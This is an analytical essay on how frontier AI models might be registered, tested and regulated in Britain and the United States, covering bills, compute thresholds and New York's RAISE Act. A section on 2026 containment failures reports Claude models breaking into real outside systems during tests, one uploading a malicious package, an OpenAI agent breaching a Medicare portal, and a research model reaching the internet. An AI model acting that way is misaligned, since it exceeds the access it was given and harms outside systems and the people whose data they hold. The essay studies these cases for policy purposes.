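A supplier can send trade secrets directly to the FDA in a *master file*, and the device maker can refer to the file in its application without reading it. A model developer could use a master file to tell the FDA about its training data without telling customers or rivals. But master files are voluntary, and a developer that sells to thousands of businesses may not think it's worth the trouble to file one for a single sepsis tool.

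Updates are another difficulty. The maker's change plan covers changes the maker intends. If the developer retires the old model, the maker has to test a replacement on the developer's timetable, unless a contract keeps the old version running.

### Britain's central support function

DSIT accepted that regulators working separately would miss some problems. It therefore planned a central team inside government to monitor AI risks across the economy, look out for new ones, and find places where regulators contradicted each other or where nobody was responsible. The team would support the regulators without replacing them.

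Its main tool was to be a risk register, a central list of dangers rather than models, and developers would not have to file anything. (Britain has a separate register for algorithms that public bodies use.) The team could have warned the medical, banking and energy regulators together about the model that ignores the last pages of long documents, but only if somebody had first told the team about the problem.

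By February 2024 DSIT had already recruited risk analysts, announced £10 million to improve regulators' skills, and promised a steering committee and a consultation on the risk register. It also asked 14 regulators to publish their plans for AI. Split equally, the £10 million would give each regulator about £700,000, enough for a small team for a year or two.

Labour came to power in July 2024 proposing binding measures on AI, but its programme named no AI bill, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The Conservatives had expected regulators to use their enforcement powers, whereas Labour encouraged them to promote AI in their sectors, according to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*. In *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, from January 2026, two cabinet ministers, Kendall and Kyle, asked 19 regulators to publish plans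 for supporting safe innovation and to report on progress every year.

The government's legislative programme of May 2026 again left out a standalone AI bill (Jones, 2026), but it included powers to create "sandboxes", which let companies try out products in real conditions under supervision. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes these as covering several sectors at once.

The government abolished DSIT that year and moved its responsibilities to two other departments and the Cabinet Office, according to the government's page on the *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. A new taskforce at the centre of government took charge of AI strategy and of the institute that tests advanced models (Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office*). The central function had lost its department less than three years after it started. Ministers could reorganise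 it without legislation because it had no statutory basis.

At the end of 2026 Britain still relies on its sector regulators, but with less confidence than in 2023. In September a government spokesperson warned against assuming that the existing framework "will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026)). By December Britain planned to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek international agreement before any dedicated British law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)).

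The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a blunter reason on 6 December, telling the BBC that a British law might lead American companies to withhold their best models and that no country could pass such a law alone. Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain creates a new regulator, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). This argument about bargaining power may be right for Britain, but it has little force in the United States, where those companies are based.

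### Can contracts get the facts out of a developer?

The main objection to the sector approach is that regulators have power over the hospital or bank that uses a model, but usually not over the company that trained it. The witness who described Britain's missing regulators also said that, outside safety fields such as medicine, very few British rules apply to developing, hosting or selling AI.

Supporters can reply that the customer can get the information and pass it to the regulator. Suppose the medical regulator lets hospitals use an AI tool for patient records only if they can show which version they have and its known faults. The hospital's contract would then require the developer to disclose known faults, give notice before changing the model, report new faults within a few days, and let the hospital share all this with the regulator.

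Liability gives both sides a reason to take the contract seriously. If the hospital may have to pay damages because a summary left out an allergy, it will want either the facts or a promise that the developer will pay. A developer that has promised this to thousands of customers has a strong reason to find faults early.

This could work faster than a registry. If the bank finds that the model skips the last pages of long documents, it tells the developer, and the developer's contracts oblige it to warn the hospital and the grid operator. The warning goes directly to the people who can stop using the model, whereas with a registry it might go through two government offices first.

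A small hospital, however, has little hope of negotiating with one of the largest companies in the world, and will probably get the standard terms. The regulator can help by requiring every hospital to include the same clause in its contract, so that a developer has to accept it or give up the whole sector. Losing the sector would be a real threat in banking or medicine, but the threat would work less well in a field where the regulator knows that businesses depend on one or two models.

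The British plan also did not set up the liability half of this mechanism. DSIT worried that too much liability for businesses using AI would discourage adoption, and that too much for developers would hold back innovation. It decided it was "too soon to make decisions about liability" and left the matter to existing law, though it admitted that nobody yet knew how well consumer or negligence law would cover AI products.

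A more basic problem is that contracts only secure the information buyers want, and better drafting can't fix this. A hospital is likely to ask about missed allergies, but it has no reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. The developer may have tested for this, but no customer will pay for the results.

British ministers have partly conceded the point. In its 2024 paper, DSIT set out a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose systems, while leaving uses to sector regulators. In October 2026 the government proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill to learn more about how AI security incidents happen (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the amendment as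 giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right, the government now wants direct access to developers, although it had argued hardest of any government for regulating uses.

A sector regulator can sometimes get such access too. British law lets the Treasury designate a company as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the financial system, and the financial regulators can then demand information from it. A parliamentary committee recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The Treasury replied that it was still gathering evidence (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). Designation would resolve the objection for banks, but a hospital regulator would need a similar law of its own.

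### What evidence would decide between them

The most direct test would be to study incidents in which one model's fault affected customers in several fields, and establish when the developer knew and when each customer found out. If most customers heard within days, a registry would add little for this kind of fault. The contracts have failed if customers learned about the fault from the news, or if three regulators each investigated it without knowing about the other investigations.

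Regulators can check whether firms are able to get the information they need from AI developers before an accident happens. A bank supervisor could ask fifty banks, large and small, to name the version of each model they rely on, its known faults and the date it last changed. If only the largest banks can answer, the smaller ones lack bargaining power, and a compulsory contract clause might be enough. If none can, developers are withholding the information from all of them. The FDA could similarly publish how often device makers couldn't get answers to its questions about models they rent.

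If the Treasury designates an AI developer, financial regulators will be able to ask the developer and its bank customers the same questions. Matching answers would support relying on the banks' contracts with the developer. If the developer has important information that the banks requested but never received, other regulators will want the same power, and Parliament will have to decide whether to give it to each of them or to one central office.

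## The case for a central authority that can test and refuse models

A registry that only keeps records cannot stop a release. Suppose a developer honestly reports on Monday that its new model gives a beginner real help in making a dangerous virus, and that it plans to release the model on Friday. Registry staff can call the developer and warn other agencies, but the developer can still go ahead. Medical and banking regulators can do little either, because no hospital or bank has bought the model yet. People who want a central authority accept registration as a first step, but they think the office that receives the filing should also be able to test the model and, if necessary, refuse it.

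### Licensing proposals in 2023

Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors made an early version of this case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Hadfield was one of them, so some supporters of registration also support licensing. The paper gives three reasons why rules that react to harm work poorly for frontier models. Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and may miss dangerous abilities even after testing. Users find ways around the safeguards on a released model. Once a developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, nobody can recall the model.

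Anderljung and colleagues wanted registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, but they also wanted safety standards and a way to enforce them. Under their proposed standards, a developer would assess a model for dangerous abilities before release, let outside experts check the assessment, use the results to decide whether to release the model, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Their options for enforcement range from voluntary certification, through a supervisor that can issue fines, to requiring a licence to release or even train a frontier model.

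In September 2023 two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline for a law that would license AI developers. Companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body and get a licence from it. To qualify, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, controlling its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants and would cooperate with other enforcers, such as state attorneys general. Because the outline covered high-risk uses as well as general-purpose models, the maker of a hospital tool might have needed both a licence from the new body and clearance from the FDA.

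### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Two years later Hawley and Blumenthal tried a different approach in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill sets up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, and requires developers to take part, but it does not create a licence.

The duty falls on anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The duty can begin before training does, because the definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to begin the training run. On request, the developer must give the department the system's code, training data and weights. McKernon and colleagues left the weights out of their registry filing. With the weights, government testers could run the model, remove its filters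 and see what it can do without them. The department would also hold copies of some of the most valuable files in the industry, which foreign spies would want to steal.

The department would test the systems under classified conditions, using teams as skilled as serious attackers, to estimate how likely each one is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill defines this term broadly, covering threats to critical infrastructure, significant damage to labour markets, and "loss of control", which includes a system doing something contrary to its instructions. A model that ignores the last pages of a document it was told to summarise in full would arguably qualify. A definition this wide would let the department study almost anything, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which models to stop.

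Under the bill, the department does not decide whether a model may be released. Nobody may release a covered system without taking part in the programme, and each day of violation carries a penalty of at least $1 million. But a developer that cooperates receives a report on the risks and may then release the model, however bad the report is. The programme is therefore not a licensing scheme, if licensing means that an activity has to wait for an official decision.

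Officials could still delay a release informally by repeatedly requesting information. A developer that has not answered a request is not complying and so cannot lawfully release its model. The bill limits requests to what is necessary for the programme, but it does not limit the number of requests or the time the department may take to run its tests.

Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing, certification and the monitoring of computing hardware. It would also develop options, "including potential nationalization", for responding if AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields seems likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Under the bill, evidence would still come before rules, as registry supporters propose, but much of it would come from the government's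 own tests instead of developers' statements.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on an industrial security blog, argues that a duty to hand over information, backed by fines, is already regulation in practice, and predicts that formal oversight will follow. It also notes that the bill provides no new funding. That is a serious weakness, because the programme's value depends on hiring people who can attack a model as well as a foreign intelligence service could.

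Sector regulators would keep their existing powers but would have no part in the programme and no right to see its results, which would go to the developer and Congress. If the testers found that hidden text in a maintenance report could make a model give dangerous advice to a grid operator, the bill would not require them to tell the energy regulator.

The department could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but the definition would take effect only if Congress passed it into law. This would stop officials from expanding their own authority. It would also prevent the department from lowering the 10^26 threshold without a vote in Congress, even as smaller training runs produce equally capable models.

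### The Senate talks of September 2026

The bill was still waiting for a vote a year later, when several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their own products could threaten human existence. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders to bring the bill forward. They cited recent incidents in which AI agents hacked into public websites, and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

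Meanwhile, three other senators were negotiating a separate bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

No text of that bill was public, so its terms come from Senate aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would cover the most capable models and impose a *duty of care*, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions. Developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the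 decision in federal court.

Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. The reported terms give sector agencies no role and would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

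An advantage of a duty of care over a licence is that lawmakers don't have to write a safety test in advance. Officials and judges can decide case by case whether a developer was careful enough, as courts already do when someone sues a surgeon for negligence. But judges can compare a surgeon with thousands of others, while only a few companies train frontier models. If all of them skip the same precaution, a court may have trouble calling the omission unreasonable.

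Less than three weeks after Gold's report, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published on 29 September. Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the arrival of a new Congress. A bill would have faced other obstacles. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, had signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before its recess, and President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and said the government already had adequate powers.

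Other ambitious proposals also met delays. One bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to a model before release. Opponents blocked it on the day a voluntary accord was signed. A fixed period of access gives testers more time than a filing on Monday for a release on Friday, but it protects the public only if someone can act on what the testers find. A voluntary accord can also provide access, but a developer may withdraw when a test result looks bad. On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

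### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government stop a model, but only through a court. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

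Frontier developers would have to let independent evaluators assess their models and practices. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could choose and pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would certify themselves, without having to meet any official standard.

Charlie Bullock, one of the two lawyers behind *Radical Optionality*, objects that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. McKernon and colleagues saw a similar problem in credit-rating firms before 2008. It matters more here because Commerce would depend on the evaluators for much of its information. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would set requirements for evaluators.

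Under the draft bill, the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complains that the draft doesn't tell judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

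The draft would also bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. If a fault in a model led to hundreds of wrong diagnoses and many patients died, Commerce could not ask a court to block the model, because the deaths did not come from a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape. The FDA could presumably still act against medical devices built on the model, but not against the model itself. This arrangement makes some sense if one trusts sector regulators to deal with uses, but the draft would need to define clearly where a model ends and a product begins. It would also need to specify whether an energy regulator that orders every grid operator to switch off a model is suspending it.

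Such a law might end New York's registry. Hashim lists the RAISE Act, which created the registry, among the state laws the draft would override, along with similar laws in California and Illinois. A federal law that replaced them would need its own filing requirement, or the government could gain a new power to stop models while having less information about who builds them.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that a power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse. Cimino compared the procedure to the way courts deal with urgent workplace dangers, in remarks quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, answers that US workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, so the danger stops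 before the case is argued. Mowshowitz wants the same sequence for AI, with a quick route to court for the developer once the model is offline.

That seems a better balance than the draft's. A developer that wins its case after a week has lost a week of sales, whereas a week's delay in stopping an escaped model could do damage no court can reverse. But officials could misuse even a short suspension, especially as a threat, and Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft this way because the executive branch had already targeted the company. Having the order lapse after a few days unless a judge extends it would address most of both worries.

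Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite the wording on state laws and review the risk thresholds. On 1 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still publicly asking the federal government to regulate all frontier developers, though *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. On 7 December Amodei distanced himself from the leaked text, saying that he had not read it and that the staff who wrote it had gone beyond their task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

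### Does knowledge without power come too late?

Whether officials need the power to refuse a model before release depends heavily on how the developer releases it. If customers use the model on the developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it within minutes of an order. Early users may already have done some harm, but an office with Hadfield's off-switch could limit it. The office could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. The case for approval in advance is therefore much stronger for models with published weights, and for models with any ability so dangerous that a few days' access would be enough to cause a disaster.

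The Senate talks give reason to doubt that lawmakers will act once the evidence arrives, as supporters of registering first expect them to. The talks stalled even though the majority leader backed them, the public was alarmed and leading companies were asking for a slowdown. If officials had learned through a registry that month that a model had a dangerous ability, they would have had to ask the same deadlocked Congress for the power to respond.

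Advocates of a simple registry can answer that governments usually have more power than this suggests. Cimino mentions export controls and national security powers, which officials could use against a model without any new law. Mowshowitz says the government has already blocked a model, Anthropic's Fable 5, in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies. If that account is right, the United States can already refuse models but lacks a procedure that would tell developers when officials may do so and how to appeal.

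### Refusing a model without a reliable test

The usual objection to a licence is that nobody can specify the test a model should pass, because a failed attempt to find a danger proves little. If testers can get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, they know it has that ability, but if they can't, the model may be harmless or they may have asked in the wrong way. An approval office would have to certify that a model is safe when its best evidence is often that nobody has yet found a problem.

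The 2023 proposals partly avoid this problem because the authority would judge the developer's conduct rather than guarantee that the model is safe. Bank supervisors can't test whether a bank will fail, so they license it based on its capital, managers and risk controls. An AI authority could check whether a developer looked for dangerous abilities, let outsiders repeat the tests and protected the model's weights. Careful conduct makes an accident less likely, but a careful developer can still build a dangerous model.

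Alternatively, an authority could refuse a model only when it finds a specified danger. The "if-then" rules that Winter and Bullock favour would work this way. Officials would need good tests for a few catastrophic abilities, but not a general theory of safety. They would miss dangers that nobody had thought to specify, which worry Anderljung and colleagues most.

With either method, many tests will be inconclusive, and the law has to decide whether a model can be released when they are. A strict licence keeps the model off the market until the developer makes its case. The Risk Evaluation Act lets the model go ahead once the developer has cooperated. Anthropic's draft lets it go ahead unless Commerce persuades a judge to block it. The choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Patients lose something every month they wait for a tool that reads scans, and the FDA is well placed to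 weigh that loss. If a model could help someone make a pandemic virus, wrongly approving it could do far more harm than a year of delay. This supports a central power to refuse models on a short list of catastrophic grounds, but is a poor argument for one office that approves every model for every use.

### What the containment failures show

Several developers lost control of AI agents in 2026, and both supporters and opponents of a central authority can cite these incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error left the tests connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment,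 but judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

Supporters of a central authority can argue that these companies were testing their own models under their own rules and made an elementary mistake. Governments also learned of some failures late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). A duty to report incidents might have shortened that delay, but a registry of models would not have.

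OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause shows that a leading developer can halt this work for 11 days. It also shows that the company didn't need anyone's approval to stop or to start again.

Opponents can point out that Anthropic's four incidents happened during tests, so a rule requiring more testing before release would have created more chances for the same mistake. Government testers can make it too, since a fifth case involving a Claude model came from testers working for the British government. Control over releases also would not have helped while a model was still inside the company. The Risk Evaluation Act, for example, forbids only releases "outside the custody of the developer".

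The incidents are better evidence for a power to inspect laboratories than for a power to approve models. A regulator can require developers to test a model on a network with no route to the internet without knowing whether the model is safe, and an inspector can check the connections. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and it says a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A law could require both measures of every frontier developer. The Risk Evaluation Act would only have the government recommend ways to contain models. Even Hashim, a harsh critic of Anthropic's draft, thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act on containment.

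## Should the company, the model or the use be registered?

Lawmakers must decide whether each registry entry will describe a company, a model, a particular use of a model or, in some newer proposals, a single AI agent. They must also choose a trigger, the fact that creates the duty to file. The trigger can concern something other than what the entry describes. In New York, whether a developer must register depends partly on the computing power behind its models, but the entry describes only the company.

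### The arithmetic behind a compute threshold

Most American proposals start from training compute, partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins. For language models, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations each token requires per parameter. The computer uses about two to multiply by the parameter and add up the results, then about four more to work backwards and find how the parameter contributed to the error.

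For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the rule gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was almost exactly this size, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, and Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it. That is above 10^25, the line at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks, but below the American line of 10^26. A model with the same number of parameters would need about 42 trillion tokens to cross the American line. Meta's model would not meet any of the first three tests in McKernon and colleagues' registry design, so its developer would have to register only if the model had some connection with a high-risk field.

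The rule covers a single pass through the training text, but developers now train models well beyond that. In mid-2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan put this later training at 10 to 20 percent of total training compute and expected the share to rise. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts it, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model used twice the original compute on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.08 × 10^26 operations, and New York would class it as a frontier model.

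Other choices can move a model across the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text that an older 400-billion-parameter model wrote. Generating each token takes only the two forward operations per parameter, so producing 15 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If those operations count, the total rises to 1.02 × 10^26 and the model crosses the threshold. New York's definition does not mention operations used to generate training data.

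Ball and Ramakrishnan list more such questions. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, its training may never end. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently and so disagree about whether a model is covered. A developer near the threshold has a reason to choose the most favourable counting method, and officials who suspect this would have to audit its training records.

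### Dangerous models below the line

Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion units of genetic code. By the rule of thumb, training it took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly a forty-fifth of the American threshold of 10^26. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, but a less careful group could include them and stay just as far below the threshold. McKernon and colleagues' lower threshold for high-risk data is meant to cover such cases.

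General-purpose models can also be trained with relatively little compute. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published with open weights in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold. DeepSeek then used it as the base for a model that competed with OpenAI's best.

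Longer reasoning causes a different problem, because it can make a model more capable without any more training. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, works through a problem before answering, and it does better on many tasks with more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding. They cite a Microsoft paper that put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters. If that is right, it would have needed about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26, more than ten times as many as Llama 3.1. Measures of training compute also miss what developers gain by running dozens of small models together, or by connecting one to tools and software that let it do more.

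In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Training a small model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the American threshold, but the model may still have learned the large model's dangerous capabilities. A law could add the large model's compute to the small model's total, but then officials would have to establish where the training text came from, which is hard if the developer is abroad or won't say.

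Foreign developers pose an enforcement problem as well as a threshold problem. Eden (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, argues that the Act's wording could in theory cover Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance and Baidu, but that the state's attorney general has no practical way to get records or penalties from a developer with no American presence. Eden wrote before the March 2026 amendments, but registering companies instead of models would not solve this problem either. Buyer verification could solve it, at least for American businesses that want to use such a model openly.

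Models that a developer keeps for its own use are easier to cover. McKernon and colleagues' registry would not include them, but a law can require developers to register when they train a model instead of when they release it. New York's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started to train a model and intends to use enough compute to qualify.

### How many models would have to register

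*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 (both 90 percent ranges). The research group Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10^25, from 12 developers, by June 2025. xAI's Grok 3, released that February, was among the first models that Epoch put above 10^26. The leading developers have released several generations of models in the year and a half since that count, so today's numbers must be higher.

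Nobody outside the companies can give an exact count, because many developers no longer publish their training compute and Epoch has to estimate it from hardware, training time and test scores. A registry would fix this only for models whose developers file.

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad threshold would subject fairly harmless models to unnecessary regulation. A broad threshold does less harm in a registry than in a licensing scheme. A few hundred short filings would not overwhelm a competent office, but they could distract it from the ten or so that matter most.

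Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. They expected a law covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute to capture about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep the workload steady but, like any rising threshold, would miss small models with dangerous abilities.

### The case for registering companies

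Ball and Ramakrishnan published their alternative in July 2025. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could instead count only spending on compute. They thought five to ten American firms were building frontier systems at the time.

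One argument for registering companies is that they change more slowly than their products. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers update their models' weights almost every week. Legislators can also follow a company's spending even if they cannot judge a new training method. A high spending threshold for registration would exempt start-ups and let a small office spend its time on the largest developers.

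Regulating the company avoids having to define what counts as a new model, for which McKernon and colleagues needed model families, a 20 percent rule and a two-year limit. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer would regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or more dangerous, whether or not it called the result a new model. Low compute alone would not exempt the retraining that led a model to recommend a hitman, though the developer would still have to notice the change.

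Some risks come from how a developer runs its business or from its models in combination, rather than from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a training method, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that guards against both. It might also own a highly capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might look acceptable in its own registry entry, but the two together could be dangerous.

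Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers. American law regulates many financial firms as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Drug law can focus on the product because what a drug maker does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. A model that a hospital rents is more like the bank's product, since the developer can change it, or fail to protect it from attackers, long after the hospital signs the contract.

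Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject using dangerous abilities as a trigger for registration, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them. McKernon and colleagues' criterion, which covers models that have already shown a dangerous ability, has this weakness. A company that already has to register because of its spending has much less to gain by not looking for dangerous abilities.

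People who disagree about how much to regulate AI have supported focusing on developers rather than individual models. One is Ball, who distrusts central regulators and proposed private certification instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants more federal oversight, recommended the same focus in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026).

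### Where a company trigger fails

The obvious way around a spending threshold is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that such a split would be easy to spot among so few developers. This seems right, and New York already adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates.

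Cheap but dangerous models are a much harder problem. Ball expects any expensive AI capability to cost about a tenth as much within roughly 12 months, so something that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost $100 million next year and $10 million the year after. A small company could then build it without coming near the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They rightly argue that the leading companies would still need special attention, but a registry would also need a way to find the others.

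A spending trigger also has to define which spending counts. The sample wording covers work on models that might match or surpass "typical human cognition", and a company could argue for years about which of its projects fit. Accountants would have to decide how to treat chips that run a public chatbot during the day and train a new model at night. Counting operations raises similar questions, but tax and financial regulators have more experience with the ones about spending.

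Revenue is easier to measure than research spending, and California and New York both use it to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties. But a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet on sale could train a frontier model and still count as small, whereas a test based on research spending would cover it.

### What American lawmakers have chosen

The main American laws and bills combine the two approaches. They cover developers based on the size of their models, then set how much each developer has to do according to its own size.

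| Law or bill | Who is covered | What developers file | With whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Incident reports and, from large developers, summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same two groups | Incident reports and, from large developers, a company disclosure statement and summaries of risks from internal use | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open |
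| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in tiers by the developer's size | Incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework, and the largest hire licensed auditors | Under secretary in the Department of Commerce | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and sent to two House committees |

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as a way to gather evidence for later policy by trusting companies to manage their own risks and giving officials the power to check. That is close to the argument for registering first, and Cuéllar, a co-author, helped propose the national registry in 2023. The paper says California still has to decide which companies to cover, so the $500 million threshold has not settled that question even there.

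New York copied much of California's law and added the company registry. It also shortened the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from California's 15 days to 72 hours. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) receives the filings, according to EconoTimes. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that DIGIT's portal opened on 10 November. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the office had made its first full-time hire only that September.

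The RAISE Act puts information about a developer in several places. DIGIT will publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so a hospital can check whether its supplier has registered. The list need not include the supplier's models. To find those, the hospital has to read the reports that the supplier must post on its website when it releases or substantially changes a frontier model. Each report gives the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, but these cover catastrophic risks and would not show, for example, that a model tends to ignore the last pages of a patient's record.

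The Act does better with models used only inside the company. Every three months, or on another schedule that DIGIT accepts, a large developer must send it a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. DIGIT may share the summary with other agencies. But each developer decides how to carry out its assessments, so the summaries may not be comparable.

Under New York's Act, smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report on each model and report critical incidents, but they don't have to register. The Act's main penalty clause also names only large developers. If a smaller developer built a dangerous model and broke the rules that apply to it, the state might have no obvious fine to impose.

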